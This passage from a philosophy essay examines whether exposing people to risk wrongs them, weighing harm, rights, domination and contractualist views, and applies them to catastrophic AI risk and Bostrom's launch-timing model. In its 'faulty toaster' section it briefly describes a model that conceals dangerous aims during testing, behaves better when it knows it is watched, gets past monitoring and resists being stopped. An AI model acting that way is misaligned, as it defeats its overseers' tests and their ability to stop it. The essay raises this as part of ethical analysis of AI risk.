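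Bowen thinks Shooter disrespected Target because she owed it to Target not to expose her to the risk, so the disrespect can't explain why she owed her that. Rowe argues that when Beth fires what she believes may be a live round, she treats Adam's life as hers to gamble with, even if the gun holds a blank. If anything harms Adam's dignity, then, it is her conduct and not his chance of dying. These objections allow that wronging people may harm them. But risk was counted as a harm in order to explain why imposing it wrongs people, and a harm that depends on the wrong can't explain that.

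Fear and precaution can harm people, but Rowe and Bowen treat such harms as effects of learning about the risk. These harms would start only when Target heard about the risk, and they would be just as bad if what Target heard were false. Some philosophers have suggested that risk harms people by undermining their ability to plan. Bowen replies that people can plan as long as they believe they are safe, and someone unaware of a risk may well believe that.

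Bowen concludes that being at risk harms people either never or only in a small range of cases. Risk is morally significant in far more cases than that, so he thinks harm cannot explain why it matters.

### Counting the same harm twice

Bowen has another objection, which applies to every version of the view. Someone exposes one victim to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock, and both victims get the shock. Most people would say that the two were harmed equally. But if risk is a harm too, the first victim was harmed more. If the shock scores 100 and each risk scores, as a crude measure, its probability times 100, the totals are 150 and 125. The result is even less plausible for two people struck by lightning, one of whom had been more likely to be struck.

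Finkelstein and Placani reply that when the harm occurs, it includes the harm of the risk. Placani compares this to a plant, which includes the seed it grew from. On this view, both victims end up with a total harm of 100. Bowen answers that without the shock they would have been at 50 and 25, so the same shock made the first victim worse off by 50 and the second by 75.

He doubts that anything could explain this absorption, but bond prices offer a model. When a company looks likelier to default, the price of its bonds falls. If it does default, the price falls the rest of the way, so the total loss can be the same however risky the bond looked beforehand. Absorption is therefore coherent. But if the company pays in full, an investor who kept the bond has lost nothing, even though its price dropped for a while. Target seems to be in the same position.

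Double counting would also distort a bystander's reasons. Suppose she can lower a risk of death from 2% to 1% before anyone is exposed to it, and score a death as 100. If risk is not itself a harm, she reduces the expected harm to each person from 2 to 1. On Bowen's crude measure, even with absorption, she reduces it from 3.96 to 1.99, so she appears to do almost twice as much good. This is hard to believe, because multiplying the harm of death by its probability already accounts for the risk.

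### Whether an asteroid can do the same harm

On several of these accounts, it makes no difference whether the danger comes from an AI developer or an asteroid. Stefánsson's example of a pure risk is a woman with a heart condition that stress could have made fatal. She never comes under such stress and dies without knowing she had the condition. Nobody imposed this risk on her. If it still harmed her, then an asteroid that had a real chance of hitting the Earth but missed could also have harmed everyone on Earth, even if nobody saw it.

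People don't want an asteroid to kill them either, and an asteroid can frighten them just as much as AI can. So if risk harms people by frustrating their desires or scaring them, a bystander who can reduce only one of two equal dangers has no special reason to choose the one the developer created. Choosing it might prevent more fear if people dread man-made dangers more than natural ones, but that depends on their psychology, and they might dread natural dangers more.

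Autonomy is less straightforward because, if it depends on how many safe options a person has, nature can reduce it too. A crevasse hidden under snow makes a route as unsafe as a trap would. Oberdiek's example includes someone who set the trap, but the argument about options doesn't depend on that person. The asteroid is excluded only if the loss of autonomy consists in one agent limiting another's choices. The philosopher Seth Lazar comes closer to this view in a passage that Bowen quotes, where he says that others harm us if they "avoidably make us dependent" on luck to escape wrongful harm. An asteroid can't make us dependent in this way or insult anyone's dignity.

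Bowen counts this as a weakness. Harm can occur without an agent, so he finds it strange that the *risk* of a falling tree should harm the person underneath only if someone is to blame. Placani could reply that an insult naturally requires someone to give it. That seems right, but it makes her account less useful to the bystander than it first appears. In the AI case, but not in the asteroid case, the bystander would be preventing disrespectful treatment, which looks more like a wrong than an additional harm. Whether that should affect the bystander's choice depends on how much weight preventing a wrong deserves.

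### How much fear AI causes

Fear is the harm that both sides accept, so it matters how much of it there is. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, recount press reports that in 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars, threw rocks at the cars and waved guns at them. The residents feared, among other things, that the cars were making their streets unsafe. Their fear was real and had consequences, but it concerned road accidents, and the reactions of a few angry people in one suburb are weak evidence of how people elsewhere feel about a catastrophe.

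A poll asking whether people are worried about AI would not measure this harm either. Many respondents may be thinking of their jobs, and someone can say she is very concerned and then forget about it for months. A survey would have to ask a representative sample whether they worry about catastrophe in particular, and what they have done differently as a result, such as changing careers or deciding not to have children.

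Reducing the danger does not reliably reduce people's fear of it. Nobody is reassured if a bystander halves the risk without telling anyone, and a company may reassure millions by falsely announcing that it has solved the problem. Someone who warns the public in order to get the danger reduced will probably frighten people at first. The AI company employees who signed the open letter in July 2026 may have frightened people, but if the danger is as real as they said, that is a weak reason to wish they had kept quiet.

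## The view that people have a right not to be put at risk

An act can wrong someone without harming her. If a man secretly reads his sister's diary and puts it back, she may be no worse off, but she had a right that he not read it. Target may have had a similar right not to be exposed to a risk of death. If so, Shooter infringed it by pulling the trigger, even though the chamber was empty.

This view is one version of the completed-wrong account, and it gives people grounds for complaint while they are still at risk. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, argues that even human rights mostly protect people against having risks imposed on them rather than against harm as such, so those rights can guide policy in advance. A law paper, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), considers AI's threat to human existence under the right to life, but adds that human rights law may sometimes favour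 using AI.

The hard part is to say which risks the right covers, because nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk.

### Making toast

On the simplest version of the view, the right covers all risks. Thomson called this the Risk Thesis and doubted it. It explains how Shooter wronged Target, but it also applies to the man who makes toast, although Smith puts his neighbour's chance of dying in a resulting fire at around one in billions. If rights are absolute, nobody may make toast, drive or light a stove. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

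McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the Risk Thesis by denying that rights are absolute. As the life-saving drug example showed, it is sometimes permissible to infringe a right. McCarthy holds that this is so, roughly, when the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who has the right. The burden of a risk is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a one in ten chance of a ten-unit harm weighs as much as a certain harm of one unit.

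The greater the risk, then, the more good is needed to justify it. The pleasure of a drive in the country justifies the tiny risk to people who live along the road. Speeding normally does too little good to justify its greater risk, but it might be permissible for someone taking a critically injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

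McCarthy also thinks that people who infringe a right generally owe compensation, even when they acted permissibly. This seems to imply that drivers owe a few pennies to everyone they pass. He replies that a guarantee can compensate people for a risk as well as cash can. Suppose someone exposes you to a one in ten chance of losing $100. He could give you $10 now or promise to cover the loss if it happens, and the promise leaves you no worse off whether or not it does. A guarantee is also much easier to carry out, because nobody has to calculate the probability or track down everyone who came through unharmed.

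McCarthy denies that there is any separate right not to be harmed, because otherwise people would have to pay twice for the same injury. So on his view, Shooter would have infringed no further right if the gun had fired.

A guarantee works for cars but not for human extinction, which McCarthy does not discuss. Nobody would be left to pay or collect, so a developer would have to pay in advance. If we arbitrarily price a death at $1 million, compensation for a 1% risk of extinction would be $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion for eight billion people. No company has that much money. A developer could answer that the benefits of AI compensate people for the risk, but it would need to show that those benefits reach each person who bears it.

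The usual objection to McCarthy is that his view makes rights too weak. People make toast because they slightly prefer it to bread. If that preference is enough to override a neighbour's right not to be put at risk, the right offers little protection. Smith points out that this objection doesn't require believing that rights are absolute, only that a trivial pleasure never justifies infringing one.

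McCarthy suspects that people already take risks to others too lightly, including very small risks to very large numbers of people. He blames the devaluing of rights in public debate on the habit of claiming a great many of them and treating each one as absolute. This is a fair reply, but it leaves unclear what a right not to be put at risk adds. Without appealing to rights, someone could weigh the good against the burden, insist on a wide margin, and agree with McCarthy about nearly every case. Fried (2012) makes a similar complaint in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* about theories of accident law that reject cost-benefit analysis. Where such theories specify how much care people owe each other, Fried finds the answer hard to distinguish from some version of cost-benefit analysis.

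McCarthy himself discusses another problem. In his example, he goes for a drive on Sunday mornings, which exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one in a million risk of death. Suppose he would get as much pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. The risk and the benefit are the same, but most people would allow the drive and forbid the game. McCarthy suggests that the player intends to put Jones at risk, while the driver merely foresees it.

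Smith answers with two more cases. In the first, a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers to make him a slice of toast if he plays this kind of roulette on his neighbour. He only wants the toast, but if he agrees, he behaves hardly any better than someone who plays for the thrill. In the second, a man doesn't want toast and switches on his toaster purely to put his neighbour at risk. His motive is nasty, but it would be vindictive to punish him for using a toaster. So the difference between playing roulette on a neighbour and making toast can't lie mainly in what people intend. If Smith is right, pointing out that they don't want a catastrophe is a weak defence for AI developers.

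### One gun in a hundred thousand

Perhaps people have a right that others not expose them to a risk of harm, but only when the probability of harm is above some threshold. This view is called the High Risk Thesis. The threshold is higher than the risk from making toast and far lower than the risk from ordinary Russian roulette.

Thomson asked how high a risk must be to count as high, which is hard to answer without being arbitrary. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that without an adequate account of the threshold, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to any right against risk. McCarthy doubts that we need a threshold, since a sliding scale already makes small risks easy to justify.

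Even if we could agree on a threshold, Smith thinks the High Risk Thesis would give the wrong results. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Someone collects 100,000 revolvers, puts a single bullet in one of them, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of killing him is one in 600,000, so on the High Risk Thesis the player infringes no right. But all of Smith's signs of a right are still present. For example, a third party could permissibly stop the player. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the player can keep adding revolvers until the game is less dangerous than an everyday activity such as making toast.

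In the other counterexample, which Smith adapts from McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He could secretly dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then face a one in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river with a million people living downstream, who would each face a one in a million chance.

If the river risks are independent, each person escapes harm with probability 0.999999, and the chance that all of them escape is that number multiplied by itself a million times:

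1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

So the river has about a 63% chance of poisoning at least one person (Smith's paper gives 64%), which makes it more than 600 times as likely as the pond to hurt somebody. But with the threshold at one in 500,000, the man infringes his neighbour's right if he uses the pond and nobody's right if he uses the river. The High Risk Thesis therefore favours the river, and any polluter could avoid infringing rights by spreading the danger over enough people.

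The Risk Thesis does better here, since a million infringements count for more than one. McCarthy argues for the Risk Thesis with his own version of the case, in which the pond carries a one in 100,000 risk of death. He admits that nobody has a settled theory of how rights add up, so he does not regard the argument as decisive.

### Harm that needs no explaining

Smith thinks the High Risk Thesis can be saved if we stop measuring risk only as a probability. Changing the measure doesn't affect the Risk Thesis, which covers every risk however small. If the man did die in the game with 100,000 revolvers, it would be terrible luck, but nobody would wonder how it could have happened. The bullet had to be somewhere, and it was as normal for it to be in that chamber as in any other, just as one set of winning lottery numbers is as normal as another. But if somebody dies because a neighbour made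 toast, people will want to know what went wrong, including whether the wiring was faulty, how the fire spread and why nobody put it out.

Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation of this sort, beyond the act itself. An outcome that needs none has an abnormality of zero. On this measure, a risk of harm is high when the harm would not be very abnormal, and Smith proposes that the right against risk covers risks that are high in this sense.

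This distinguishes roulette from making toast, however many revolvers there are. Smith still thinks probability matters, and he accepts that roulette with 100,000 guns may be morally preferable to roulette with one. But he thinks no number of guns could make it morally equivalent to making toast.

Whether polluting the river infringes anyone's rights depends on details that the original story leaves out. Suppose the amount of the chemical that reaches each person varies, and the larger amounts are harmful. Then it would take no special explanation for any particular person to fall ill, so the polluter infringes a million people's rights. He can't avoid this by spreading the risk, because if it would be normal for *someone* downstream to be harmed, it would be normal for at least one particular person, and if they are all in the same position, it would be normal for each of them.

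If there is a high fence along the river and trespassers are punished, anyone who is poisoned must have climbed the fence, which calls for an explanation. Smith accepts that, if this makes the harm abnormal enough, dumping the chemical infringes nobody's right, even if the chance of a victim is still 63% because so many people live nearby. He admits that some readers will balk at this. It is hard to accept, because a man who expects his waste to poison somebody has not done enough by making sure that each poisoning would have an unusual explanation. Smith advises those who think the river case is always worse to stop trying to derive that conclusion from a right against risk alone.

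It is also unclear why the need for an explanation should matter so much to the person at risk. Smith offers a tentative answer based on responsibility. If making toast kills a neighbour, the man who made it is only partly responsible, because a gas leak or bad wiring also contributed. The roulette player would be fully responsible for a death, even if only one of the 100,000 guns he chose from was loaded.

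Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, object that a harm can count as maximally risky on this account because it happens in just one normal possible situation, even if it fails to happen in countless others. They note that it would be perfectly normal for a particular uranium atom to decay within the next year, although the chance is only one in several billion. We can adapt their example to a gun that someone aims at a sleeper and sets to fire if that atom decays. The probability of death is about as low as in the toast example, but on Smith's measure the risk is as high as in ordinary roulette.

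Many people would still object to the gun, so the example is not a refutation. But they would probably object less than they would to a six-chamber revolver. Hirvelä and Paterson prefer a measure that combines how many possible situations contain the harm with how close those situations are to the actual one. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that a different interpretation of maximal risk partly avoids their criticisms.

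### A faulty toaster or a loaded chamber

Smith doesn't apply his account to AI, but it raises the question of whether a catastrophe caused by an AI system would need a special explanation.

Someone who thinks developers do not know how to give a powerful system the aims they intend will say no. On this view, a disaster would follow from what everyone already knew about how companies build these systems, so the chamber is loaded. A more optimistic person will say that several separate things would have to go wrong. The model would have to acquire dangerous aims, conceal them during testing, get past the monitoring and then defeat every attempt to stop it, which sounds more like a toaster fire. Both people could put the risk at 1% and still disagree about this.

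Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the risk because they find a *rogue* system implausible. But a person could also cause a catastrophe by using an obedient system to make a weapon. In Smith's terms, this person resembles the trespasser at the river, whose own choice takes some of the responsibility away from the polluter. The trespasser had to climb a fence, however, and if a developer gives millions of people access to a system with few safeguards, it takes little explanation for one of them to misuse it.

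The answer also depends on what the developer has checked. Smith's reply to critics, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, stresses that abnormality is always relative to evidence. One example is radon, a radioactive gas that building materials can release. If we know only that such materials release little radon on average, a batch that releases a lot needs no special explanation, but it does need one if the batch has passed thorough tests.

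A new AI model that nobody has tested is like the unchecked batch, and the harmless record of earlier models is only an average. Good tests would make it more like the toaster. But an AI model, unlike radon, might behave better when it is being tested, and Anthropic admits that it may underestimate how often models recognise tests. If a model passed its safety tests and then caused a disaster, it would not be very surprising to learn that it had known it was being tested. So the most capable models are probably closer to the loaded chamber than their test results alone would suggest. Monitoring that works whether or not a model suspects a test would make them more like the toaster.

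Suppose a developer installs enough safeguards to make a catastrophe abnormal, but the probability stays at 1%. On Smith's proposal taken alone, the developer may then infringe nobody's right. This is very hard to accept, because a 1% chance of death is 5,000 times the threshold of one in 500,000. Smith mentions in a footnote that people could have two rights, one against probable harm and one against harm that needs no special explanation. If people have both, the developer infringes the right against probable harm. At 1%, this is true with or without the safeguards, so the comparison with toasters matters mainly to people who think the probability is tiny.

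### Eight billion people and one outcome

In the river case, whether one person downstream is poisoned has no bearing on whether another is. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, however, people's outcomes are linked, so a 1% risk to each person is roughly a 1% chance that all eight billion die.

If eight billion people each faced an independent 1% risk of death, about 80 million would almost certainly die. The AI risk is instead a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases.

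The High Risk Thesis applies more easily to a danger that kills everyone or no one, because the chance that it kills *somebody* is the same as the chance that it kills any particular person. If the group faces a 1% risk, so does each member, so a threshold for individual risk also covers the risk to the group. A polluter, by contrast, can impose a large risk on a group while keeping each member's risk below the threshold.

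The threshold can still fail to reflect how much is at stake. Writing about AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. A threshold for individual rights doesn't follow this rule, because each person's death is the same harm to her whether she dies alone or with everybody else. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would fall below Smith's illustrative threshold and infringe nobody's right, although the expected number of deaths would be 8,000.

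Smith thinks that people may ignore even some extreme outcomes. Suppose you are choosing between two supermarkets, and the road to one passes some diplomatic buildings. Driving that way makes it very slightly more likely that you will crash into an envoy on the way to urgent talks and so cause a nuclear war. It would be absurd to choose your supermarket on that basis. This is a good objection to taking every imaginable disaster seriously, but it offers little reassurance about AI. It is hard to explain how a shopping trip would cause a nuclear war, whereas people who build AI systems have themselves described how those systems might get out of control.

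The Risk Thesis sets no threshold that a risk must meet, so on that view a developer who puts everyone at risk infringes eight billion rights. The count is accurate in that each person has her own complaint, but it can mislead as a measure of how bad the act is. Exposing more people in the river case makes it more likely that somebody gets hurt, whereas a larger population doesn't make an AI catastrophe more likely, though more people would die in it.

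The same eight billion infringements would occur if each person's 1% risk were independent of everyone else's, making about 80 million deaths practically certain. Some people would think that worse than a 1% chance of extinction because so many people would surely die, while others would think the chance of extinction worse because it might leave no survivors and no later generations. Neither counting infringements nor adding up burdens in McCarthy's way can settle this disagreement, since each person bears the same 1% risk in either case.

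The number of rights infringed also doesn't depend on the size of the risk. A developer who imposes a 2% risk on everyone infringes as many rights as one who imposes a one-in-a-million risk on everyone. McCarthy would say that the bigger risk needs far more justification. That is sensible, but then the burden of justification distinguishes the two risks, not the number of rights infringed. This matters for a bystander who can lower a risk without removing it, because doing so leaves that number unchanged.

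### At someone else's mercy

These proposals all concern how harm might come about, while Maheshwari and Nyholm look at the relationship between the people who impose a risk and those who bear it. They draw on republican political philosophy, in which one person *dominates* another by having the power to interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. The usual example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. He is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow.

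On their account, imposing a risk can dominate people by making their safety depend on somebody else's unchecked decision. In March 2020, janitors at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had made them clean rooms without telling them that people with the coronavirus had used those rooms. Janitors who escaped infection had the same complaint as those who fell ill. The self-driving car companies in Arizona had moved their tests there from states with stricter safety rules, and no law required them to consult residents. After a car nearly hit his son, one father said, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake."

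The account explains how a pure risk imposition can wrong people, since domination does not depend on the outcome. It also clearly fits AI, because nobody can move away from a global catastrophe, whereas residents of a suburb could in principle move. Douglas et al. (2025) use the idea of domination to examine cases in which decisions about an AI system harm people who had no say in them. Laws, courts and customers limit AI companies' power, but mostly by threatening a penalty afterwards, and nobody could impose a penalty after human extinction.

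McCarthy's theory deals less well with people's lack of a say. He thinks people who are about to infringe a right should normally ask first, unless asking would be too onerous, and that asking becomes more onerous as the number of people grows. A developer who puts everyone on Earth at risk would then have the strongest excuse for not asking. On the domination account, the number of people does not excuse denying them a say. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people at risk a role in the decision, or setting up institutions that can check the decision-makers.

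The main difficulty is that the account seems to cover too much. People who throw a frisbee in a park put others at slight risk without asking them, and drivers constantly depend on each other's decisions. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such acts may involve some domination, which counts against them, but that the benefits often outweigh it. This reply closely resembles McCarthy's defence of the Risk Thesis and faces the same objection. If frisbee players dominate nearby picnickers, domination is less serious than it sounded. The reply is also hard to reconcile with their paper's claim that imposing a risk in a way that dominates people is likely to be impermissible whatever the benefits.

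Maheshwari and Nyholm could rely more on their own conditions for domination. A frisbee player can't injure people with impunity, because the law may make her pay, and the picnickers can easily move. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination comes in degrees, so they could say that the picnickers face hardly any and the janitors face a great deal.

But if domination depends so much on checks and exits, it can change while the danger stays the same. A law that gave the public real control over AI development might end the domination without lowering the 1% risk of catastrophe. An engineer might secretly halve that risk without giving anyone more control. People would have reason to welcome both changes, though most would presumably care more about the lower risk of death.

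The account is also limited to relations between adults, and Maheshwari and Nyholm concede that it does not obviously explain what is wrong with putting a baby at risk. They allow that risk impositions can be wrong for different reasons. An AI catastrophe would threaten babies as well as adults, so even if domination is part of what makes imposing that risk wrong, the babies' complaint must rest on something else.

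## Whether AI risk can be justified to each person exposed

A developer that risks a baby's life may owe her a justification, even though she cannot ask for one. This idea underlies the contractualist version of the completed-wrong account, which starts by asking which risks a person could justify to everyone exposed to them. McCarthy and Smith instead start with a right against risk and then struggle to say which risks it covers.

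### Which risks people can justify

This form of contractualism comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, so millions of people cannot pool their small objections. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would be much worse for somebody else. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing a man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is stronger than any one person's objection to the discomfort, so killing him is wrong however many people it would help.

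Kumar applies this to risk. He would judge whether the speeding driver wronged the parent and child by asking whether people could accept a general permission to drive like that on a residential street. He would compare drivers' typical reasons for wanting to get somewhere quickly with the typical reasons people on the street have for wanting to avoid injury, which weigh less the less likely an accident is. Kumar considers only typical reasons because no driver could find out the plans and temperament of everyone he passes. If the objection to permitting the speeding is stronger than any objection to forbidding it, people can reasonably reject the permission, and the driver had no licence to treat the parent and child as he did.

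The driver has to apply the principle before he knows how the drive will end, so whether the risk is permissible doesn't depend on whether the car hits anyone. Kumar therefore sees no sharp line between exposing people to harm and harming them. A reckless driver who injures someone has taken an impermissible risk that turned out badly.

The theory has two advantages over its rivals. On this theory, Target can demand an answer from Shooter ten years later because Shooter owed her a justification and never had one. This was difficult to explain on the harm-based account. The theory also permits making toast, because a neighbour's objection to a one-in-billions chance of dying in a fire is weaker than most people's objection to never using a toaster.

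A defender of the harm-based account could reply that these principles exist to prevent injuries, so breaking one wrongs nobody who escapes injury. Kumar thinks this overlooks the relationship between the driver and the stranger. He compares it to the relationship between siblings, which people don't choose but can conduct well or badly. The driver damages a relationship of mutual respect by ignoring the stranger's reasons for wanting to stay alive, even if the stranger never notices. This won't persuade someone who thinks strangers only owe it to each other to avoid causing harm.

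### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualists disagree about when people should raise their objections. Much of the recent argument concerns a case from Johann Frick's 2015 article "Contractualism and Social Risk". *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) and *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) both discuss it. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second has a 999 in 1,000 chance of leaving each child completely healthy, but if it fails, the child dies. The children's outcomes are independent, so about 1,000 would die.

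*Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger scores full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The first vaccine gives each child an expected score of 8, and the second gives 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick would choose it. He could tell the parents of a child who died that he had acted in that child's best interest.

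*Ex post* contractualists look at the burdens that people can be expected to end up with. With the second vaccine, some child will almost certainly die, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. So they have to choose the first, even though any sensible parent would want the second.

The ex ante view gives strange results in other cases. In an example of Rüger's, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the others. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will disfigure the hostages and reduce their scores from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, on both views you should save her, because she has by far the strongest objection. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected score is about 9.62 if he shoots at the weak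 box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should now let Zeta die, but it is hard to see why hiding who is in each box should make that right.

Endörfer explains that "ex post" refers to the outcome one should expect when acting, not to what then happens, so neither view relies on hindsight. Suppose debris from aircraft has a one in a million chance of severely injuring each of ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. We should expect about ten of them to be injured, so the ex post view forbids the flights unless the victims get enough compensation. It would forbid them even if, by luck, no debris ever fell on anyone.

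Critics think this makes the ex post view far too strict. Barbara Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) goes further and argues that principles which never consider how many people are affected would rule out nearly all ordinary activity, since almost everything people do carries some risk to others. Endörfer replies that compensation makes most such activities acceptable, and that the ex ante view is callous about how people are compensated. Paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to each person who gets hurt. Because the ex ante view judges only prospects, a farmer who loses an arm could not object to getting the 50 cents. But Endörfer accepts that nothing can compensate a person for death, so this reply does little to excuse activities that kill people.

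On either view, whether an act was permissible doesn't depend on whether the risk leads to harm. But the views seem to differ about whom the act wronged if no harm results. On the ex ante view, everyone exposed has a complaint because their prospects were poor. On the ex post view, the decisive objection belongs to whoever ends up injured, so if nobody is injured, nobody can make it. The act would then be wrong without wronging anyone, which is what the harm-based account implies about Roulette. Suikkanen avoids this result by letting people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they have to live with. Endörfer also allows objections to unfair or degrading conduct whatever its results, such as shooting at people's legs with a partly loaded gun and offering to pay for any injuries. With these additions, an ex post contractualist can say that Shooter wronged Target.

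Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is close to certain that at least one person will suffer it. Flights over farms meet this condition, but a 1% chance that AI kills everyone on Earth does not, because there is a 99% chance that it kills nobody. Endörfer says that below this threshold, even ex post contractualists might discount a harm by its improbability. So the ex post view, which looks stricter, could forbid the flights but treat the risk of extinction quite leniently. That seems the wrong way round, and it suggests that near-certainty is a bad threshold for dangers that kill everyone or no one.

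Another proposal, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount people's complaints only by objective risk, not by risks that merely reflect our ignorance. If the way a company trains a model already settles whether the model is dangerous, there would be nothing to discount, so everyone would have either a full complaint or none, and the developer wouldn't know which. The ex ante view, which Kumar holds, is easier to apply to AI.

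### People who do not exist yet

Kumar thinks a risk can also wrong people who will live centuries later. He uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a community buries nuclear waste because this makes life somewhat better over the next century. The site is safe for at least three centuries. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people an incurable disease that kills them at about 40.

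The choice of energy policy affected who met whom and when they had children, so none of the victims would have existed if the community had chosen differently. Their lives are short but worth living, and the policy did not leave any of them worse off. This makes it hard to explain how the community wronged them, though it is natural to say that it did. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

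Kumar replies that what we owe people seldom depends on exactly who they are. The community could foresee that people would live near the waste and would have the usual reasons for not wanting to die at 40. Those reasons outweigh a modest improvement in someone else's standard of living. Whoever lives there later can therefore say that the community wronged them, and Kumar thinks this is true even if the waste never leaks.

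Parfit anticipated that someone in the victims' position might say what he would say himself, that if a choice gave him life along with a right nobody could respect, he would gladly waive the right. Kumar answers that even if the victims cannot wholly regret the decision, they can still blame the people who made it for showing too little concern for whoever came later. This seems right about blame, but it is less clear that the decision wronged the victims rather than only showing that their ancestors were selfish. Kumar insists that it wronged them, partly for a practical reason. People usually put what they owe each other ahead of more impersonal aims, so if nobody owes anything to future people, a government could too easily put present jobs ahead of the climate.

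Kumar's argument covers children born between the reckless decision and the disaster, but not people who never exist because of an extinction. Even if the gamble succeeded and later generations were born, they could not complain that a developer nearly prevented their existence, because Kumar does not count an interest in existing among the reasons that people can bring against a principle. They could complain about a risk of something they would have to live through, such as permanent rule by an AI system, which would be much more like the buried waste. Someone who thinks the loss of all later generations is the worst thing about extinction needs a reason that does not depend on wronging them.

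### Surgery or roulette?

A developer could try to justify the risk to the people now alive by saying that they are dying anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about the risk of extinction from AI, makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly in ways that a superintelligence might learn to prevent.

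His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. If it goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. A person would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With *x* as the probability of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

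(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. His formula then implies launching when the risk falls to

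(1/40 − 1/1,400) ÷ (1/40 + 0.105) ≈ 19%,

where 0.105 is the continuous rate equivalent to losing a tenth a year. If the risk starts at 50%, this means waiting for about nine years. If it starts at 2%, it means launching at once, and waiting would make sense only if research were removing about 70% of the risk each year. Bostrom goes on to add complications, such as people caring less about years in the distant future, and some of them lengthen the wait. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it.

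Bostrom warns that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody can just choose a launch date, and a badly designed pause might move the work to less careful developers. The models count only people already alive. They show that, on these assumptions, life expectancy would go up even with a 97% risk, but they don't show that such a risk would be acceptable.

The disagreement with Häggström is partly about what people stand to gain. His taxi driver risks his passengers' lives to save five minutes, which nobody could justify to them. In Bostrom's picture, the taxi is taking them to hospital. If superintelligence would cure ageing, surgery is the better comparison. But a contractualist would still object to comparing a launch now only with no launch ever. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, points out that people can reasonably reject a risk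 if they could get a similar benefit with less risk. If a safer operation will be available next year, a patient has a good objection to having a dangerous one now, unless he would die before then.

### One cure, two patients

Some people will die before a delayed launch of AI. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. Contractualists cannot settle this conflict by averaging across people.

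Suppose a healthy 20-year-old expects to live another 60 years, and a dying 80-year-old expects one more. A successful launch would add ten years to each of their lives, and a failed one would kill them both. Waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 1%. We can ignore the small chance that the 20-year-old dies in the meantime. These made-up figures give the following expected years of life.

| | Never launch | Launch now, 2% risk | Launch now, 20% risk | Launch in ten years, 1% risk |
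|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 68.6 | 56 | 69.4 |
| 80-year-old | 1 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 1 |

The 20-year-old does best if the developer waits, and the 80-year-old does best if it launches now. At a present risk of 2%, she would lose 0.8 expected years if it launched now rather than later, while he would lose 9.8 if it waited. His objection to waiting is much stronger than hers to launching now, so if expected years are all that matters, launching now wrongs neither of them.

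If the present risk is 20%, she loses 13.4 years if the launch goes ahead now, and he loses only 7.8 if it waits. She can then reasonably reject a principle that permits the launch. The launch wrongs her, but it doesn't wrong him, at least not by endangering him, because no other option gives him better prospects. So an act can wrong one person and not another even when both face the same risk of death.

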